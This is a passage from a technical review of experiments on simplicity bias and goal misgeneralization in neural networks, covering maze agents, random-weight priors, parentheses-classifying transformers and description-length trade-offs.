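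Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues that lacked such checks. In that experiment, agents were trained to reach a yellow line. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem, apparently because they had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. But the software shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half of the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the original line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects and trained 100 new agents, most of which still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line.

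The experiment should measure competence separately from preference, because an agent that moves aimlessly around a maze will also end up on one object or the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preference against the average length of its episodes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. They also measured accidental visits by making one object invisible. Agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the visible one, so choosing an object in 80% of episodes amounted to a full preference for it.

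### Looking for a third rule

An agent may follow a rule that the experimenter never thought of. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retells a case from animal psychology in which rats learned to navigate a maze whose walls differed subtly in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these rats turned out to be using the smell of the paint instead.

The yellow-line agents seem to have done something similar. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find the yellow line using either one. An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a pure red line on a black background, so it heads for the yellow gem whatever the gem's shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by offering agents a choice between a green line and a red line. The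 agents' choices explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent contest between colour and shape was therefore largely between colour channels, although other factors may also have contributed.

When a test has only two options, an agent following a third rule must still choose one of them, so its choices tend to look like a weak preference. Adding a decoy tile that satisfies neither goal makes such an agent easier to detect. In classifiers, the sign of a third rule is good performance that the known cues cannot explain. Scimeca and colleagues saw this in photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity together did not explain how their networks reached 100% accuracy on data like the training set.

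Another check, used by Shah and colleagues, is to replace one feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen example. This breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. With two equally common labels, accuracy falls to 50% if the network relied entirely on that feature, and stays the same if the network ignored it. Randomising both features at once should reduce accuracy to chance. If accuracy stays higher, the network is using something else in the input to predict the label.

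Researchers should also report unstable training runs. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies language models whose training sentences fit competing grammatical rules. It reports that mixing simple and complex sentences made training unstable, and that the final models fell into two clear groups only after unstable runs were excluded. A choice rate computed from the stable runs alone would have hidden this instability, one of the main effects of competition between rules. Small experiments can also miss rare outcomes. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one network in 500 learns a particular goal, a researcher would have to train about 1,500 networks to have a 95% chance of seeing that goal even once.

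### The predicted choice rate

The textbook prior fixes the strength of the simplicity bias. A more general version lets it vary. Let K(g) be the complexity of goal g in bits, and suppose that

P(g) ∝ 2^(−bK(g)),

where b measures how strongly training favours simplicity. If the complex goal is d bits longer than the simple one, dividing the two probabilities gives odds of 2^(bd) in favour of the simple goal, and its choice rate is

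p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−bd)).

The textbook prior has b = 1, and b = 0 means no simplicity bias. For a gap of three bits, the textbook prior gives odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the simpler goal, or a choice rate of 89%. With b = 0.1, the odds are 1.23 to 1 and the choice rate is 55%.

Mingard and colleagues found a pattern in networks with randomly drawn weights that gives the exponential form some support. Scimeca and colleagues cite a more general version, an upper bound on a function's probability with two constants in the exponent. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) adds that these constants depend on the complexity measure and the architecture, but not on the function. In the limiting case that the paper calls fully chaotic, every function is equally likely, so b is zero. Because the result is only an upper bound, a simple function may be much rarer than the formula suggests.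 The result also describes random weights, and training may strengthen or weaken the bias.

The number of networks needed depends heavily on b. Suppose that a researcher wants an 80% chance of telling the choice rate from one half, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation is

n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½) ]².

For p = 89% this comes to about 10 runs, and for p = 55% to about 730. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. With exactly 10 runs, at least 9 must agree, which happens 69% of the time if the true rate is 89%. Twelve runs raise that chance to 86%.

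| Gap in bits | Choice rate, b = 1 | Runs needed | Choice rate, b = 0.1 | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | about 70 | 52% | about 6,500 |
| 3 | 89% | about 10 | 55% | about 730 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 6 | 67% | about 70 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 6 | 89% | about 10 |

Scimeca and colleagues trained each of their networks from 10 starting points, which is enough to detect a strong bias but far too few to detect a weak one when the gap in complexity is small. Environments that need less computation make many more runs practical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so 730 runs would take about 20 days on one processor instead of more than three years.

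### Varying the gap in graded steps

The table might suggest using one pair of goals with an enormous gap, since a few runs would then detect even a weak bias. Such an experiment could show that networks choose the simple goal, but it would say little about why. Any two goals differ in other ways besides complexity, and some of these differences will escape the controls. Let a stand for everything else that favours the simple goal, so that

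log₂(odds) = a + bd.

If networks learn the simpler goal by 8 to 1 at a gap of three bits, b could be 1 and a could be 0, or b could be 0 and a could be 3, in which case complexity had no effect. Training with thousands more seeds would measure the odds for that pair more precisely but would not separate the two explanations. The result can depend heavily on which pair is used. In the yellow-line experiment, replacing a red line with a green one changed which goal many agents appeared to have learned.

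The experiment should vary d and hold everything else fixed. In the tile maze, each goal could depend on the parity of half the squares in a strip. The simple goal's strip would always have 10 squares, while the complex goal's would have 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20. Grey squares would pad the shorter strips to the same size. Specifying which squares count takes about 8 bits for a strip of 10, and each further pair of squares adds about 1.9 bits, so the gap in complexity grows from zero to 9.5 bits in nearly equal steps. The slope of the log odds against this gap is then an estimate of b.

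The experiment should include a step in which both goals are equally complex. If networks still favour one goal, some other difference between the two is affecting the result. Each step also needs several pairs of goals, with different squares counting in each, because the quirks of a single pair affect all of its runs in the same way.

The points may not fall on a straight line. A choice rate that stays near one half and then jumps to nearly 100% would suggest a threshold, perhaps where one goal becomes so much faster to learn that the network never starts learning the other. Long parities are also much harder to learn by gradient descent than their short descriptions suggest, so the researcher should plot the results against code length from a training run as well. If the line is straight for one measure and bent for the other, that is evidence about which measure describes the network's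 bias.

Scimeca and colleagues' four cues form a rough ladder of complexity. Their residual network, a common type of image classifier, favoured colour, then size, then shape, then orientation. This matches the order of the complexity estimates, a match that would occur by chance one time in 24. But colour differs from orientation in far more than complexity, and the gaps in complexity are too large to measure b. Colour and size are 3,400 parameters apart, so even if b were only a hundredth of a bit per parameter, the predicted odds in favour of colour would be about 17 billion to one. Any larger value would predict the same unanimous result.

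Features built for the experiment work better. Shah and colleagues arrange the two labels in alternating bands along a number line, so that separating five bands takes four cuts and separating seven takes six. With Paren's parities, a researcher can set complexity by choosing the number of bits and, separately, set predictivity by choosing the share of labels to flip.

### The missing reinforcement-learning experiment

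In 2022, two participants in a summer school on AI alignment asked in a forum post whether reinforcement-learning agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. They suspected so, because a goal that takes fewer parameters to specify leaves more of them free to vary. Networks with that goal should therefore fill a larger region of the space of possible weights, and training should be more likely to end there.

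They suggested training a few hundred networks and studying the distribution of outcomes. A version that needs less compute would start from one trained network, disturb its weights, retrain it briefly and see where it ended up. They also considered overwriting random parts of the network, guessing that a complex goal would break sooner. Neither had time to run any of these experiments, and the post contains no results.

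The disturb-and-retrain idea is workable, at least for classifiers, since Scimeca and colleagues had already used it in 2021. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large disturbances, while networks that started near shape, size or orientation solutions drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. This is consistent with simpler rules occupying larger regions, though it does not show that their simplicity makes the regions larger.

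As of December 2026, no published reinforcement-learning study appears to have varied goal complexity in graded steps. Brown and Young came closest, testing 298 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects. But they trained each agent with a single seed and did not measure the goals' complexity, so their finding about shape and colour cannot be used to estimate b.

Reinforcement learning makes the experiment harder because an agent's own moves determine which situations it learns from, so two agents given the same mazes end up with different training data. *SimBa* (2024) cites this shifting data as a reason it is hard to compare the simplicity bias of different architectures after training. It instead scores an architecture before training, by measuring the complexity of the functions it computes with random starting weights and averaging 1 divided by that complexity. This is quick, but it assumes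 that architectures which compute simple functions before training also do so afterward. A choice rate doesn't require that assumption, but it depends on when the researcher stops training, since Elliott and colleagues found that agents pass through simple policies before they reach complex ones.

### Reading the goal from behaviour or from internals

Inferring an agent's goal from how often it chooses each tile can give the wrong answer. An agent that wants both tiles and takes the nearer one will seem to have whichever goal the layout of the test mazes favours. Experimenters can detect this by moving the tiles. If the agent makes a long detour past one tile to reach a second, it is pursuing the second tile.

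Brown and Young also tested whether the agents' choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. If the predictions had been no better than chance, it would have made little sense to say that the agents had goals for those objects.

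The experiment should include behavioural tests, rather than rely only on looking inside the network for the goal it represents most strongly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives a good reason for this. The researchers trained small networks on strings of 32 bits to report two features through separate outputs: an easy one, the value of one bit, and a hard one, the parity of four others. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, so the two features played an equal role in the networks' behaviour. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in activity in the layer just before the output each feature explained.

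The easy feature explained far more of the network's activity than the hard one did. A plot of the activity along its two main directions of variation showed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature, with almost no visible trace of the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Someone who looked only at the network's internal activity would probably conclude that it had learned the easy feature and little else.

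The order of learning causes part of the gap, which was smaller in networks that learned the hard feature first. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, so its traces may be spread over several intermediate results. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the relevant bits and also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished and sometimes reversed slightly.

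This bias is a problem for research on simplicity because it produces apparent support for the hypothesis even where behaviour gives none. Researchers cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment, because it varies with the architecture and training method. In image tasks, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected for the easiest feature, but residual networks represented shape most strongly, although shape was the slowest to learn. When the small networks were trained with the popular Adam algorithm and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, they slightly favoured the hard feature.

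Changing a network's representation of a feature is more informative than measuring how strong that representation is. *Searching for Goals* describes a 2023 study of a maze-solving agent that represented a feature imperfectly correlated with its intended goal. Changing that representation could change where the agent went, which is evidence that the agent was using it. In the tile maze, a researcher could change the network's representation of the left strip's parity without changing the image, and see whether the agent turns towards the other tile.

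## Which rule do small networks learn when two rules fit equally well?

The choice rate predicted in the last section depends on the prior, which researchers can measure in very small networks. They draw every weight at random, record which function the untrained network computes, and repeat this millions of times. A function's share of the draws is its prior probability.

### What random networks compute

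These experiments mostly use Boolean functions, which are rules with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 2¹²⁸ different functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If random networks computed all of them equally often, a researcher would not expect to see the same one twice.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found that a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises. They mainly measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's truth table, but other complexity measures gave similar results.

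*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (final version published in 2025) repeats the measurement with 100 million random networks, each with ten layers of 40 units. With ordinary starting weights, b is close to 1, so a function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity, as in the textbook prior.

The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, however, so the two effects cancel out, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. The bias strongly favours a particular simple rule over a particular complex one, but it need not favour a simple rule over many complex rules combined. Anyone arguing that AI systems will acquire simple goals therefore has to consider how many complex goals would also earn full reward.

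The measurement covers only the most probable functions, because a function is counted only if it appears in the sample. 100 million draws give little information about functions with probabilities far below one in 100 million. The average function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the shape of the curve at that level is an extrapolation.

The 2025 paper also varies the strength of the bias toward simple functions, which earlier work could not easily do. Its networks use the tanh function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. Drawing their starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. At the widest setting, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times more probable than average, but complex functions were so much more numerous that most of these networks computed complex ones.

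The paper then trains both kinds of network on 64 rows of a truth table and tests them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training rows perfectly. Across 1,000 random starts, the networks with ordinary weights most often learned a simpler function than the one that generated the data, while the networks with wide weights typically learned a more complex one. Both kinds fit the same rows without error, so the difference came from their inductive biases.

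### Does training follow the prior?

Networks are normally trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. This could add a bias of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training a million networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits. They compared the results with a million samples from a Bayesian model, which approximates drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data.

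A function here means a particular labelling of 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions are possible. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of each sample. The two samples also matched, though less closely, for other architectures, datasets and training algorithms.

This is good evidence that most of the bias exists before training. It is weaker evidence about which of two particular rules a network will learn, because the two probabilities for a given function typically agreed only to within a factor of ten. That is close on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. But if two rules have equal prior probability and training favours one by a factor of ten, networks learn that rule 91% of the time instead of 50%.

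*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests the match on Boolean functions. It predicts the complexity of what a trained network learns from

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m.

Here P(K) is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, m is the number of training examples in the set S, and ε_K is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity. The last factor approximates the chance that such a function gets every training example right. The formula matched the main trends for both strongly and weakly biased networks. Changing the prior changed what the networks learned in the predicted way, which makes it more likely that the prior causes the preference.

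The prior depends on label balance as well as complexity. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies the bias towards functions that give most inputs the same label, and proves that adding layers of a common type strengthens this bias in infinitely wide networks. An experiment comparing a rule that outputs "yes" half of the time with one that outputs "yes" 2% of the time may therefore be measuring the effect of label balance.

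In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) report that networks favour functions that can be written as a short logical formula in a standard form, an OR of several ANDs. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, strengthens this preference.

### Early experiments with tied features

In the first experiments on choices between designated features, networks strongly favoured some features over others. Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks could rely solely on the simplest of several features that predicted the label. Combining the votes of several networks did little to reduce this reliance. In the same year, as Paren recounts, Hermann and Lampinen studied which features image networks learn first and proposed the linear-readout measure of simplicity mentioned earlier. Scimeca and colleagues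 then found the order of preference described earlier, from colour to orientation.

These studies used pairs of features that differ greatly in complexity, or in other ways that make one much easier to use. Paren's parity experiments include an even more lopsided comparison, in which a network can fit the training labels either by finding the short parity rule or by memorising each label. When trained on 8,000 labelled 16-bit strings, about an eighth of all possible ones, both a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) and a plain feed-forward network learned the parity rule and labelled new strings perfectly.

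When Paren used 18-bit strings and only 2,400 examples, the transformer reached 99.3% accuracy on the training strings and 53.7% on new ones, so it had mostly memorised the labels. The parity rule takes fewer than 16 bits to describe, while the memorised labels take about 2,400. If the network had simply preferred the shortest description, it would have learned the parity. Such a preference can matter only if gradient descent can find the rule, and parities provide very little gradient signal.

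### Counting or nesting

The most informative experiment so far uses two rules that are both short. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data:

- **Equal counts.** A string is valid if it contains as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
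- **Proper nesting.** A string is valid if it has equal counts and no point in it has more closing than opening parentheses before it.

Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid one broke both rules. To tell which rule a network had learned, the test used 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting, such as "))((". A network that only compares counts would accept all of them, and one that checks nesting would reject them all.

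Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay. They trained each combination 15 times, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind seen in training, but they behaved very differently in the test.

| Layers | What the 90 networks did in the test |
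|---|---|
| 1 | 72 followed equal counts; 18 went by the first symbol; none learned nesting |
| 2 | About 2% leaned towards equal counts; most leaned towards nesting; 15 rejected at least 90% of the strings |
| 3 | 20 followed equal counts; 13 rejected at least 90% of the strings; the rest varied widely |

The networks that relied on the first symbol accepted test strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. This rule would misclassify half of the invalid training strings, so the networks can't have been using it alone during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from an early stage of learning, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through a similar phase, which supports this explanation.

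These 18 networks may instead have learned a third rule, "equal counts and an opening parenthesis at the start", which is longer than counting and shorter than nesting. The experiment was not designed to test this rule, but it fits every training string, because a properly nested string can't begin with a closing parenthesis. It also predicts exactly what the 18 networks did in the test. All 18 came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

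Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting, and two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting. At the highest weight decay, every two-layer network learned nesting. If weight decay strengthens a preference for simple rules, as it does for logical formulas, then nesting is the simpler rule for a two-layer transformer and counting is the simpler rule for a three-layer one. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the settings.

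The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move a network's test score by more than 90 percentage points. The simplicity argument requires low path dependence, and that assumption fails here for at least some settings. The two rules also differed in timing, and networks that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the training data.

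Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing because the networks form clusters, which fairly describes the one-layer networks but not most of the deeper ones. Of the 180 deeper networks, only 28 rejected at least 90% of the test strings, including three that rejected every string, and a little over 20 clearly counted. Most of the others followed neither rule consistently, so a choice rate that put each network in one category would hide much of their behavior.

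### Forming questions

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with 79 small language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. The models learned to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules agree whenever the main clause's auxiliary comes first, as it did in all the training examples.

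The two rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The rule that moves the first auxiliary produces a question beginning with "Doesn't", and the rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces one beginning with "Does". The 79 models differed essentially only in their random seeds, and all of them were perfect on sentences like those in training. In the test they again formed two clusters. About 53 of the 79, or 67%, leaned towards the main-clause rule, judging by the statistics that Li and colleagues report.

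The main-clause rule seems more complex, because it requires finding the main clause, while the other rule requires only reading from left to right. Under the formula for the choice rate, a 67% preference for the main-clause rule corresponds to odds of two to one, or one bit in its favour. Either the models have some other bias that outweighs simplicity, or the main-clause rule is not more complex for a network that already tracks clauses to predict words.

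### What attention patterns predicted

An attention head is a part of a transformer that sets how much weight to give each earlier symbol. Li and colleagues looked for heads that track nesting by giving high weight either to the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones or to all the other positions. They examined the heads only on strings like those in training, then used the results to predict each network's behaviour in the test.

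Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. The head was not necessary, since about a third of the networks that rejected most of the strings did not have one. In the question task, the corresponding sign was a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 59 models with this head, 76% leaned towards the main-clause rule, only moderately more than the 67% of all models that did.

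An attention head can predict which rule a network follows without implementing that rule. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one kind of nesting head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but networks with another kind became better at it, so the attention patterns that predicted nesting had been interfering with it. In the question task, the same intervention on the relevant heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

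Examining a network's internals can therefore help researchers predict which rule it will follow if they have already tested many similar networks. Examining a single network on its own is a less reliable way to identify its rule.

### Sensitivity and noise

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, compare transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. They measure a Boolean function's complexity by its average sensitivity:

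I[f] = Σᵢ Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ).

A function's sensitivity is the expected number of single-bit changes that would alter its output for a random input. A function that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 0, and the parity of four bits has a sensitivity of 4, because flipping any of those bits changes the answer.

Earlier work had found that transformers prefer low-sensitivity functions more strongly than LSTMs do. Peters and colleagues trained both types of network on data in which random errors had flipped some input bits but the labels were still correct. They trained 300 networks of each type on majority rules over three or five bits, and even at modest noise levels the best LSTM did worse than the median transformer. Transformers also learned a four-bit parity from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did.

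Unusually, these true rules are also the best rules for predicting labels from noisy inputs. For most functions, noise makes a different, less sensitive rule the best predictor, so the results mix the effects of simplicity and predictive accuracy. Peters and colleagues confirmed this with 3,200 randomly chosen functions. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but typically failed to learn the true function when a less sensitive one predicted the noisy labels better.

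One experiment separated the two factors with a "trap", a task in which a less sensitive rule predicts the noisy labels about as well as the true rule. The true rule outputs "yes" when three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and the noise flips each bit with a probability of 20%. By direct calculation, the best rule for noisy inputs outputs "yes" for two, three or four ones. It is right 62.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the true rule, and its sensitivity is 2.6 instead of 3.5.

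In 19 runs, the transformers generally moved towards the less sensitive rule, though a few came much closer to the true one. The LSTMs learned neither rule and memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues penalised low sensitivity during training, the transformers learned the true rule, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is fairly direct evidence that a bias towards low sensitivity had kept them from learning that rule. The less sensitive rule was also slightly more accurate, so the two rules did not fit the data equally well.

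The rules "three or four ones" and "two, three or four ones" differ in how often a small change to the input alters the answer. They take about equally long to state, and each needs two cut-offs, so the experiment does not show that transformers tend to learn the rule with the shorter description. Since the LSTMs learned neither rule, their results don't show which one they would be more likely to learn.

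### Changing the bias by design

A network's activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input, strongly affects its inductive bias. The most common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Unlike tanh networks, ReLU networks have a bias that hardly changes with the spread of their starting weights. According to Paren's literature review, work by Teney and colleagues in 2024 suggested that the bias also depends on other standard components, including connections that skip layers and steps that rescale a layer's activity.

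In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function instead of fixing it in advance. For image classification, the best functions they found were nearly identical to ReLU and a close relative. For tabular data, numerical prediction and some algorithmic tasks, networks did better with activation functions that favoured more complex solutions. Such functions also helped on tasks where a network could otherwise rely on a shortcut, which is the case most like learning an unintended goal.

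Simplicity bias therefore comes partly from design choices that proved successful, often on images. A designer who expected the intended rule to be the more complex one could in principle make a network more likely to learn it, but this would also make other complex rules more likely, including many that nobody intended.

### Does "simplest" mean the same thing for every network?

The random-weight experiments are good evidence for a general bias toward simplicity. The exponential pattern appears with several measures of complexity and, in ReLU networks, with many distributions of starting weights. A related theoretical bound applies to a much wider class of systems than neural networks. Trained networks of several architectures largely follow the probabilities the Bayesian model predicts, and quite different networks can find a short parity rule when memorising would fit the data equally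 well. These results would be surprising if each architecture were biased toward an unrelated kind of simplicity. When one solution is hundreds of bits longer than another, most reasonable measures rank the shorter one as simpler, and most networks that can learn both favour it.

But this settles little when both rules are short, as the parentheses experiment shows. A program for equal counts keeps a running total and checks that it ends at zero. A program for nesting also checks that the total never falls below zero, so it is slightly longer. Other measures rank nesting as the simpler rule. The figures below are for random strings of 20 parentheses.

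| Measure | Equal counts | Proper nesting | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a program | Shorter | One extra check | Equal counts |
| Share of strings accepted | 17.6% | 1.6% | Nesting (more lopsided) |
| Average sensitivity | 7.0 | 0.64 | Nesting |

None of the one-layer transformers learned nesting, although they should have if transformers generally favour low sensitivity and sensitivity on random strings is the right measure. A plausible reason is that one layer of attention can compare the totals of the two symbols by averaging over the whole string, whereas checking for nesting requires first computing a running total at every position and then looking for violations. In line with this, Li and colleagues found no nesting heads in the first layer of any network. Without separate runs in which only nesting fits the data, it isn't clear whether the one-layer networks preferred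 counting or could not learn nesting.

An LSTM reads the string in order and can keep a running total, so the extra check takes little extra computation. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the parentheses task, and every one rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none of them learned the counting rule. Which of the two rules is simpler thus seems to depend on whether the network averages over the string or reads it in order.

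Some of the apparent differences between architectures may come from network size and training settings. Li and colleagues' LSTMs had about 250,000 parameters, while their transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward networks, and used a different learning rate and weight decay. Even if these factors explain some of the differences, "simplest" would hardly have a single meaning, because the rule a network learns would depend on them as well.

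On balance, the evidence supports a general bias against solutions with no compact structure, but not a single ranking of short rules that holds for all networks. Predicting which of two short rules a network will learn requires measuring their complexity for that kind of network, for instance by the code length from a training run. Extrapolating from other networks can fail even within one family. Li and colleagues used only depth, number of heads and weight decay to predict which of their transformers would learn nesting. When the prediction could draw on networks with the same settings, it ranked a randomly chosen network that learned nesting above a randomly chosen one that did not 95% of the time. For combinations of depth and weight decay that it had not seen, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

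## Does the simpler rule still win when the complex one predicts better?

In most of the experiments so far, the competing rules fitted the training data equally well. This is rare in real data, where a shortcut usually fails on a few training examples that the intended rule gets right. Information theory gives an estimate of how many of these counterexamples it should take to outweigh the shortcut's simplicity.

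### The description-length trade-off

Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes the total length as |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the rule and |D:H| is the length of the labels given the rule. For a classifier, |D:H| is the usual training loss summed over all examples. Standard training has no explicit term for |H|, so a network that behaves as if it were minimising the total must get its preference for short rules from its inductive bias. A penalty on large weights is not equivalent to a penalty on |H|, because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its later decimal places.

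Let L be the number of bits needed to describe a rule. Let ε be its excess bits per label, meaning how many more bits a label costs under this rule than under the best possible predictor. Over N examples, the expected total is

L + N × ε,

plus an amount that is the same for every rule. A complex rule c is therefore cheaper than a simple rule s when

N > (L_c − L_s) / (ε_s − ε_c).

Suppose the complex rule is 200 bits longer but saves 0.05 bits per example when encoding the data. After 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 examples, the saving makes up for the extra length. A perfect rule saves about 0.05 bits per example over one that is wrong about once in 180 examples. The simple rule therefore fails on about 22 of the 4,000 examples, and each failure adds about 9 bits to its total description length. If it failed only once in a million examples, it would take about 9.4 million examples to make up for the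 complex rule's extra length. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when mazes rarely distinguish two goals.

If the two rules fit equally well, the denominator is zero and the threshold is infinite, which matches the earlier inequality for reinforcement learning. The complex rule still needs 200 more bits whether there are ten thousand examples or ten billion, so a designer who wants the network to learn it has to add examples on which the two rules disagree.

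Memorising is an exception, because a memorised table gets longer with every example while a general rule does not. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this to predict a critical dataset size below which networks would memorise, though they measured complexity by the size of the weights rather than in bits. They also predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that a network that had already learned the general rule would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough dataset.

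The threshold formula is Bayes' rule in another notation. If a rule's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−bL), as in the formula for the choice rate, the odds in favour of the complex rule after N examples are

2^( N(ε_s − ε_c) − b(L_c − L_s) ).

In the 200-bit example with b = 1, the simple rule is 32 times more likely at 3,900 examples, and the complex rule is 32 times more likely at 4,100. With b = 0.1, the complex rule would overtake the simple one at 400 examples. The dataset size at which networks switch rules therefore gives another estimate of b.

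Evidence may also build up more slowly than this. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences drawn from a limited set of tasks. A network could learn the general pattern behind the tasks, which is simpler, or memorise the particular tasks, which fits the training data better. Memorising takes over after an amount of training

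N = [ C / (γ × Δloss) ]^(1 / (1 − α)),

where C is the penalty for the extra complexity, Δloss is the difference in fit, and α and γ are constants that determine how fast evidence accumulates. With α = 0 and γ = 1 this is the formula above. With α = 0.5, a threshold of 4,000 becomes 16 million. After Wurgaft and colleagues had fitted three constants, their model closely predicted how near each network's outputs would be to either strategy, with correlations of 0.98 or more in three kinds of task. The complexity penalty was smaller in wider networks, so larger models may switch to a complex but more accurate rule sooner.

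### Digit, colour and watermark

Marty and colleagues tested the description-length account on a version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colour added. A network has to say whether each digit is at least 5. The images contain three clues, and the experimenters can adjust each one:

- The shape of the digit determines the label. Flipping a share of the labels makes the shape less predictive.
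- Colour depends on the label and on which of two environments an image belongs to. In one environment, images labelled "high" are red and the rest are green, and in the other the colours are reversed. The more one environment dominates, the better colour predicts the label.
- A watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge, reveals the environment. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns, which the network must memorise to use this clue, so larger banks make it more complex.

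The watermark alone carries no information about the label, but the watermark and colour together determine it exactly, even when the experimenters have flipped the label.

Marty and colleagues measured each clue's complexity by its prequential code length on the shuffled images described earlier. They measured its predictivity by the loss of the same networks on the original images.

They then set up two contests. In one, colour competed with the digit in images without watermarks or flipped labels, a quarter of which came from the rarer environment. Colour was therefore right 75% of the time, while the digit was always right. Specifying the labels once the colour is known takes 0.81 bits per label. The table below applies the threshold formula to this contest, using an illustrative complexity gap of 1,000 bits.

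| How often colour is right | Excess bits per label | Examples needed before the digit rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,230 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 2,130 |
| 98% | 0.14 | about 7,070 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 88,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the digit-versus-watermark experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. Marty and colleagues put 50 patterns in each bank and flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy. The theory predicts that networks will use the digit at moderate dataset sizes and the watermark combined with colour at large ones.

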